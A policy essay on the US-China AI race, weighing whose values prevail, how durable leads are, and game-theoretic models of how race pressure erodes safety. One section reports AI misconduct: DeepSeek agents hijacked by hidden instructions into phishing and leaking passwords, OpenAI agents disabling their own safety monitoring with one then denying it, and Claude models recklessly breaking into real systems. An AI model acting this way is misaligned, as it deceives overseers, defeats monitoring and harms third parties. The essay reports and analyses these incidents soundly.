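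The owner's intentions are even harder to test. Chinese content rules control what the public can read and organise. A security ministry that wanted to track protesters would have no use for a model that refuses to discuss protests, and would presumably order one without those limits. Outsiders who tested the public model would then learn about the government's censorship policy, but almost nothing about how the government would use AI itself.

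### Safety practices in the two countries

Some people also use "aligned" to refer to safety practice, and on this American companies did better in CAISI's 2025 tests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with most overtly malicious requests when testers used a common bypass technique. Agents running on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in material they read during their work, such as an email. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords, NIST reports.

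This is a large gap in security, but Chinese society is not necessarily the cause. DeepSeek had less compute and less experience with business customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, and either could explain its models' weak defences. Chinese developers also publish few safety evaluations, so outsiders know less about their precautions. The comparison covers one Chinese company's models from 2025, which is not enough to rank two countries' developers at the end of 2026.

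Moonshot has since given up some of its model's hacking ability to limit misuse. NIST found that Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at them in June 2026. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

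Leaving material out of training is a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model, because users can switch off a filter but can't easily restore training that never happened. But the effect was modest. The previous version scored 33% on the same test, so the new model is still far more dangerous than the old one if misused. Moonshot's decision shows that a Chinese company will give up some performance for safety, and that a developer's practices can change faster than its society.

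### American agents that disobeyed

American developers have better defences against outsiders than DeepSeek had, but in 2026 they repeatedly failed to control their own agents. The OpenAI swarm that attacked Hugging Face was one of many cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. In two of them, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

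Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed the models as well as the error, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

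None of these companies wanted this to happen, and American political values don't explain it. The incidents also can't show that American companies have less control than Chinese ones, because companies that disclose their failures look worse than those that don't, and Chinese developers may have had similar accidents.

### Uncontrolled systems and obedient ones

Some people conclude from such incidents that the nationality of the leading developer hardly matters. They argue that a system nobody controls carries no society's values and would harm people in Beijing and Washington equally. They think the contest that matters is between people and systems they can't control, and that a faster American programme might be the first to cause a disaster.

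An AI system can be dangerous even when it is under human control. An authoritarian government that controlled a frontier system could use it to watch its citizens more closely, depend less on the loyalty of soldiers and officials, and threaten other countries. Americans should also ask what their own government would do with such a system, but elections and courts give them at least some means to object.

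Both positions can be right, and a simple calculation shows how they fit together. Let a loss of control count as 100 units of harm, and let *h* be the extra harm if the Chinese government, instead of the American one, has an obedient frontier system. Let *p* be the probability that the leading developer loses control, with a separate value for each country. The extra harm from a Chinese lead is then

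100 × (*p* in China − *p* in the United States) + (1 − *p* in China) × *h*.

Suppose *h* is 20. If both countries have a 10% risk of losing control, a Chinese lead adds 18 units of expected harm. If both have a 60% risk, it adds only 8, because there is less chance that anyone will have an obedient system to misuse. If the risk is 20% in China and 10% in the United States, a Chinese lead adds 26 units, more than a third of which come from the difference in safety.

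These numbers are invented, but they separate questions that the phrase "other values" combines. Comparisons of safety practices help in estimating the difference between the two risks, and the agent incidents of 2026 show that the American risk is not zero. The value of *h* depends mainly on how the Chinese government would use a frontier system and how much power the system would give it over other countries. A chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square provide very little evidence about either.

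## Whether leading at the frontier decides whose values prevail

How much harm a Chinese lead would do depends largely on how much power a frontier system gives the government that controls it. A lead could bring lasting influence if it gave a country enough military or economic power to dominate the others, if it kept growing once AI did most AI research, or if people everywhere came to depend on the country's products and standards. These routes require leads of very different sizes. A country would need a huge advantage to disarm a nuclear power, but a company can win customers abroad with a model that is months behind.

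### Military dominance

People who expect AI to settle the rivalry between countries often speak of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a country might get there. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research, and the leading country moves further ahead. It uses its better AI to develop new weapons, such as missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, huge drone swarms and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. It then disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and permanently shuts down their AI programmes.

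In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his *Situational Awareness* essay *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time.

Whether a lead of months is enough depends on how fast AI is advancing. If research ran ten times as fast in both countries, a seven-month lead would amount to nearly six years of progress at today's pace, and the gap in ability would be ten times as large as it would be today.

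Even then, the leader might not be able to dominate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes AI progress as a series of capability levels. Very advanced AI might well defeat a country that has only today's AI, but a rival just one level behind could probably still defend itself. To dominate, the leader may need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15.

A rival with nuclear weapons would be even harder to dominate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear. To do that, it would have to find nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down the missiles or disable the command systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist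 James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks that hackers could reach.

Countermeasures take time, though. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which American shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. If AI suddenly made submarines easy to find, no country could replace them even within the two-year lead Anthropic hopes for. A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but would probably take both very fast progress and a breakthrough against nuclear forces.

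### Economic dominance

A country could also come to dominate by outgrowing the others. Tom Davidson's August 2025 essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, explains how a small lead could have this effect. Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI and robots did the work, a larger economy could build more of them and grow faster, so growth would keep accelerating. If this lasted long enough, the leader might produce more than 99% of the world's output.

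Suppose that two countries follow the same path and one is six months ahead. The leader's economy is then larger by six months of growth. If output doubles every 20 years (about 3.5% growth a year), the leader is 2% larger. If output doubles every two years, the leader is 19% larger. For the leader to be 99 times as large, output would have to double about every four weeks. Davidson thinks that economies could double within weeks at the limits of technology, but a six-month lead would bring overwhelming economic power only if growth came close to that rate.

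Trade and the spread of technology would also help the followers. Forethought concludes that the leader could outgrow the world, "but only if it was trying hard to do so", for example by keeping its technology to itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader objects that people leak and steal ideas at human speed, which would be far too slow if the leader's research ran 100 times as fast as normal. This is a good objection as long as people do the spying, but followers might have AI for that as well.

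### Whether a lead reinforces itself

Anthropic argues that a lead in AI can last because a developer with more compute can run more of the experiments that produce better algorithms. As models do more of the research, the leader's better models also help it build their successors. Anthropic expects this to turn the American advantage in compute into “a durable lead in AI itself”.

Anthropic has long believed something like this. Amadori and colleagues quote an earlier pitch deck in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. It is too early to call that prediction wrong, because it concerns the models that come next. But in autumn 2026 the American lead was still about as long as usual.

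Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement will produce a permanent lead. Better models will speed up research, but each new gain will be harder to find. Shortages of chips, factories and electricity would slow the leader further, and the follower would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. The lead would become permanent only if each round of improvement sped up the next by more than the added difficulty slowed it down.

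Knowledge also spreads from leaders to their rivals. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but competitors could learn from the release alone that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often causes its rivals to speed up too.

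Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process used to make the most advanced chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on skills that engineers can't learn from a paper. But AI companies need the chips that this lithography produces, so part of the American lead in AI is also the kind that lasts. They think OpenAI's o1 model moved the contest from compute to algorithms, where Chinese companies can compete more easily. But companies are devoting a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, which suggests that compute still matters just as much.

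Rivals could also end a lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would stop the best-funded state hackers. They also point out that if AI improves itself very quickly, the leader is more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would have a decisive advantage. A lead could become permanent only if research moved too fast for rivals to copy or disrupt but slowly enough for the leader to stay in control.

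### A race without a finish line

Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies that someone can win once and for all, and his administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest to the space race. Arbel and Tokson answer that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but AI has no comparable endpoint. Countries will keep copying and overtaking each other, so one could win for good only by conquering its rival, disabling it or frightening it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson argue that if American leaders want that, they should tell voters. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest with no finish line. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean.

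A lead can still be valuable in a race that never ends. Prasad and Welch argue in *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk essay from the time of GPT-4, that this is why the United States has to compete. Unlike a runner in a marathon, where only the order at the finish matters, a country in a rivalry between armed states must never fall behind, because its rival could take advantage at any moment. They also fear that the first country to develop economically transformative AI will grow exponentially richer than the other, and wealth tends to decide long wars. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan had better equipment and tactics at first, but the Allies overwhelmed them with the output of their factories, many of them converted from civilian production.

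But Prasad and Welch also define this kind of race as one in which countries can reverse their wins and losses. A country that fell behind in AI for a year could recover, unless its rival attacked during that year or got too far ahead to catch. Their argument is therefore a good reason to avoid a long or dangerous gap, but it doesn't support the claim that whoever leads at any given time decides whose values prevail.

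### What a country needs besides models

Bauschard asks what it means for a country to lead in AI. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles, hospitals and government offices. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. If Chinese systems could attack American infrastructure and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, the United States would be in serious danger even if its best model scored higher on benchmarks.

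Bauschard applies this to Amodei's warning about AI-driven drones. To use them in a war, a country also needs minerals, components, factories, energy, trained engineers and a way to get the drones to the battlefield. Prasad and Welch's history supports this, since the Allies won partly by producing more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons.

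One reply comes from Amodei, who argued in January 2025 that if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably devote more talent and money to military uses and might take a commanding lead with the help of its large industrial base. On this view, the United States needs better models to offset China's industrial advantage.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Amodei's picture of China in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He argues that China is good at developing technology but slow to spread it through the economy. For example, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies. Ding also finds that China's armed forces share technology, facilities and staff with civilian industry less efficiently than America's do.

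Anthropic and Ding also disagree about timing. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into the field within weeks. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and its main effects were on communication, transport and logistics. AI could spread faster because software needs no new wiring, and a new hacking tool might well be ready within weeks. Drones and reorganised armies would take longer. A lead of a few months is therefore most dangerous in cyberattacks, where the leader can use it before rivals catch up.

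### What deregulation buys

If leads disappear quickly, removing safety rules to extend them makes less sense. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight provides. That belief holds only if a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead and rules cause substantial delay.

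Abiri's main evidence that leads don't last is the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. On the Arena website, the gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. But the test results overstate how far China caught up, because the gap has to shrink when the best models score close to full marks. The Arena gap had widened again by March 2026.

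The lead in months is a better test. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety. Nearly two years later, the lead was about as long as its average since 2023. The rules were light, and nobody knows what would have happened if Trump had kept them, but deregulation has produced no visible lasting gain. A large gain was unlikely because dropping safety tests would probably save a company no more than about a week, and competitors who copied its models would share the benefit.

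Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. A British scheme that let financial companies test new products under supervision cut their approval time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But these cases compare a well-run regulator with a slower one, not with no regulator at all. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The evidence that good rules cost little is better than the evidence that they make companies faster.

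### Influence without leading

A country does not need the best model to spread its AI around the world. In Anthropic's darker scenario for 2028, cheap Chinese models reach customers, especially in poorer countries, through data centres that Huawei and Alibaba run on older chips. Anthropic expects this to give Chinese leaders significant influence in those markets.

Chinese models already have users in the West, including the American businesses that use them for routine work. ChinAI reports that Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic says that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models, but gives no figures. A model can therefore attract users in the leading country while trailing at the frontier. These cases don't show how large its share is, and they provide little evidence about poorer countries,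 where low prices matter most.

Using a Chinese model does not always mean accepting its politics. Perplexity previously offered a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove its censorship. Beijing also cannot take back a model that someone has downloaded. Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5 overnight, so a closed model may give its home government more power over foreign users than an open-weight one does. Data centres differ from downloaded models because the company that runs them can stop the service or hand over data to its government.

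Ding doubts that exported technology spreads authoritarian government. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the earlier American hope that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. They don't expect Chinese internet technology to increase repression in countries whose governments are not already authoritarian. Their view is compatible with Anthropic's warning about surveillance exports, since such equipment can help existing autocrats without creating new ones.

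Influence through adoption may not last either. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have weak network effects, meaning a chatbot does not become much more useful when more people use it. Customers can therefore switch when they find something cheaper, faster or more reliable. Switching is harder when a model is part of other software. Microsoft has built its AI assistant into Office 365, which Abiri notes has more than 400 million paid users. A cheap model that becomes part of widely used software could have more lasting influence than a better one that people open in a browser.

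### Why a large lead may provoke an attack

A government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently may prefer to fight while it still can, even if it is wrong about the danger. A private company's lead could also cause this fear. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system surpassed human players at the board game Go, as part of American state power.

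Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

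Prasad and Welch fear that China will attack Taiwan if the United States loses its lead, while Bauschard fears an attack if the American lead becomes overwhelming. Both could be right, because a government that expects its position to get worse feels pressure to act now or never, which Prasad and Welch call "temporal claustrophobia". Chinese leaders might feel it if they had briefly caught up, or if they saw the United States pulling away. Whether the lead is growing or shrinking may therefore matter more than its size, and a sudden American sprint would be especially risky.

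Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by credibly promising not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the power to do so. China has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that it will use it. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, they would see a 12.5% risk of subjugation. If American promises lowered the chance they gave to the United States using its advantage to 20%, that risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to prevent a war.

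Such promises are hard to believe. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough and then break its word, because it would gain far more than it lost in reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. A sincere president could also leave office, or change his mind once he had that much power. Patell and Guest think restraint could still help, because a rival that doubts anyone can gain a decisive advantage needs less reassurance. But promises are least convincing when the American lead is largest, which is also when China most needs them.

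### Power inside the winning state

An American victory in the AI race would protect democratic values only if American institutions could still control whoever commanded the winning system. An elected president who wanted to stay in power could use a frontier system to avoid relying on soldiers and officials, just as an authoritarian ruler could. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

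Rendall and colleagues are replying to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a large lead and then use part of it for safety. His plan works only if China does not attack first, if it then accepts American terms or the United States can disarm it with bearable losses, and if the American government cares enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration.

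The danger of American misuse makes a Chinese lead look less harmful by comparison, even though China's government already faces fewer limits. That danger grows with the size of the American lead, because foreign rivals would be less able to restrain a government that its own citizens could no longer control.

### How much depends on the rival's response

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to work out whether a country should race. The middle column of the table shows the value that supporters of racing assign to each outcome for a country, and the last column shows Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised values. They lower the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain, and the value of both countries racing because a race makes catastrophe more likely.

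| Outcome for a country | Supporters of racing | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this is no longer true in the last column, because a country whose rival doesn't race gets 3 whether or not it races itself. But racing is still better if the rival races. With these revised numbers, restraint is therefore the better choice only if it makes the rival less likely to race, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it does.

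Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. Using the supporters' numbers, the United States should hold back only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that China would then hold back too. With the revised numbers, a chance of more than one-third is enough. These thresholds are only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers to rank the outcomes, not to measure them.

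China's intentions therefore matter a great deal. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no real race yet, because governments invested little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies published many of their models. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, still thought in October 2026 that China was not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. They warned that it might start if it believed the United States was racing. Public behaviour is limited evidence, though, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it.

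## How race pressure affects safety

Restraint looks better in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised game partly because they assume that a race makes a catastrophe more likely. The usual reasoning is that precautions take time and computing power, so a developer that fears losing will take fewer of them. If that is right, a country that refuses to restrict AI keeps more of its lead but accepts more risk, and the fifth premise of the argument depends on how much more. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematical models. There is less evidence about real behaviour, and it consists mainly of an experiment with volunteers and the safety policies that two AI companies have rewritten with their competitors in mind.

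### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the first AI ends the race.

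A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 1, that lets the least capable team tie with the most capable team, if that team takes every precaution. If μ is 10, the extra point equals only a tenth of the range in capability.

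Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

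*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to a few cases. The percentages are useful only for comparison with each other, not as forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure μ for AI.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
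|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity makes a race more dangerous because losing is worse. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous too, because a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins. With more competitors it wins less often, while the benefit of edging ahead stays the same. But when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Extra teams can then make the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal. For example, at a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

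Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of knowledge more surprising. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety. If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by enmity, which is the highest level at which the second team gains nothing by skimping. A leader that is far ahead can therefore take every precaution and still win, but one with a close rival takes fewer. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high and skill matters, but it can be safer when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, as in the second row of the table.

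Both sides of the American dispute can find support in this model. The leader's formula is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a long lead lets a developer be careful. It also shows what a safety law in one country might do when two teams know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3. With no law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If a law forces the leader to take every precaution, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls to about 30%, but the second team gets the AI. By the model's values, the leader is worse off (0.28 instead of 0.5), while a bystander who doesn't care who wins is better off (0.7 instead of 0.5).

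### A decision rule for one country

A government that is considering a restriction can use the same values to compare two policies. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *w* the country's chance of winning and *e* its enmity towards the rival. Then

expected value = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*(1 − *w*)).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the average value of the outcome if catastrophe is avoided, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 1 − *e*.

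Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing gives the country a 90% chance of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe, while restricting gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 5% risk. If *e* is enmity, racing is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.1*e*) and restricting is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.4*e*). Restricting is therefore better if *e* is below about 0.34, which means the government thinks a rival's safe win would be less than about a third as bad as a catastrophe.

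If the restriction lowers the chance of winning only to 85%, it is better than no restriction at every level of enmity. With these risks, even a government that considered a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe could let its chance of winning fall to about 81%. Testing rules that delay a company by days hardly change the chance of winning, so they are clearly better than no restriction if they noticeably reduce the risk. A long halt by one country is much more likely to be worse than no restriction.

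The rule uses the same risk of catastrophe whoever wins, so the example assumes that the rival becomes safer when the first country restricts. Suppose instead that the rival's AI has a 15% risk under either policy. Restricting is then better only if enmity is below about 0.24. If the rival's risk is 30%, the threshold drops to about 0.07. If Amodei is right that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies avoid, that is a serious argument against a restriction that gives up the lead. But the rival might take more care under less pressure, which would raise the threshold again.

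The rule also leaves out everything between a safe win and a catastrophe, such as a war over Taiwan, misuse of AI by the winning government or cures that a delay would postpone. It treats the choice as final, although a government could restrict now and speed up later if its rival came close. It also uses enmity to represent many different fears about a rival's victory, from trade rules to military domination. The rule is mainly useful for identifying what two people disagree about. For example, Trump's position implies that restriction barely lowers *p*, while Amodei thinks that it lowers *p* a lot and that a country with a lead can restrict development without lowering *w* much.

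### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1, and a team at that level sees no difference between losing the race and human extinction. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. They model two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that could build superintelligence, and use four variables:

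- the capability gap between the two countries;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser benefits as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of a catastrophe to both countries, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which gives the weaker country more of a chance.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each country either races or pauses. A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. Racing against a country that has paused improves the chance of winning. The model's variables determine which of four situations, called worlds, the countries end up in.

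| World | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Does what it expects the laggard to do | Does what it expects the frontrunner to do |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Suppose the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (0.1). Under the paper's formulas, two equally capable countries both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, they are in the Trust world, where each would pause if it were sure the other would, but race if it expected the other to race. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

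The outcome changes when one country has a lead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice. If the loss from a catastrophe is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Johnson and Trump warn about this outcome, but here the frontrunner pauses out of self-interest, knowing that its rival won't. Its chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to under 6%, because a catastrophe can now happen only if the laggard wins. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2, pausing is worth 0.51 to the frontrunner and racing is worth 0.45.

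The laggard also pauses once the cost exceeds 3.56. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the laggard pauses at a cost of about 2.2. Promising the loser a share of the benefits could therefore persuade a laggard to stop racing, as could a pact in which the leader shares knowledge.

The result depends heavily on what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause. In their equations, when both countries pause, one of them still wins and builds superintelligence without risk. That is closer to perfectly careful development than to the moratorium they defend. A real moratorium would delay the prize for both countries, and nobody knows how to build superintelligence without risk.

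The 15% figure is also fixed, and it comes from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those researchers judged the arrival of advanced AI as a whole, not how much danger a race adds. If racing carried only a 5% risk and gave a correspondingly smaller boost to speed, the laggard in the example would keep racing as long as the harm from a catastrophe was below about 5.9.

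Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise how much harm a catastrophe would do, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and President Biden's order on AI safety. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Trump has since rescinded Biden's order and dismissed warnings of catastrophe. In the model, governments act on the harm they expect, so a president who expects little will race even if the actual harm would be enormous.

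### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two competing states, a number called decisiveness determines how reliably a small performance advantage wins the race. At zero, the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

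Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage can decide the winner, because states are then strongly tempted to cut corners. They have little reason to do so if it hardly improves their chances. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race to build the atomic bomb followed this pattern. Around 1940, scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission, and estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States knew much better what it had to do, and it spent far more on speed.

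Decisiveness also determines whether states should know how capable their rivals are. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, because neither expects the weaker one to win, but states that discover they are close compete harder and drop precautions. In a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. This corrects the impression from the Armstrong model that public knowledge is nearly always dangerous between bitter rivals.

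The contest between American and Chinese AI developers falls between the public and private cases. Anyone can compare released models, but companies keep their strongest ones secret for months. People disagree about how decisive the contest is. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about imminent human-level AI, because experts thought it was decades away. AI has advanced much faster since then. If AI systems soon do most AI research and a small lead grows quickly, the race will be more decisive, and news that a rival is close will be more dangerous.

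Secrecy can also make a race worse. In the late 1950s the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how a state takes risks when it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the example is about how fast a country built weapons, not how carefully, so it supports their point about speed better than their point about accidents.

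In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions matter too, because both states run dangerous tests during the race. This fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models break into outside systems, and not all of them can be in the lead. In this version, states are less careful because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, they choose half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as they do when only the winner's count, unless conditions are so favourable that they would have taken every precaution anyway.

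Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race between a democracy and an autocracy. They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, based on research showing that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. The democracy then takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy, because it expects an autocratic rival to take few. If this is right, a more careful American society would not by itself make American AI development safe, because the extra caution would partly disappear in a race with China.

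### What the models take for granted

All three models assume that safety precautions only slow a developer down. If the slowdown is small compared with the advantages of skill and compute, the pressure to drop precautions mostly disappears. A high μ in the Armstrong model represents this case, and testing that takes 1% of a company's compute is an example. Some precautions may even save time by preventing some of the failed training runs and forced pauses that Parrack describes. The models fit better where safety would require a company to stop using AI to build its next AI, because that would slow it down directly.

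The models also assume that the race has a permanent winner. If followers usually catch up soon, losing matters less and enmity should be lower. Developers who believe in a final victory may still race for it, so a slogan such as Trump's can create some of the pressure in the models even if it is wrong. Finally, the models assume that players know the risks accurately and choose what is best for themselves. Real governments and companies contain people who disagree about those risks and leaders who have staked their careers on winning.

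### An experiment with volunteers

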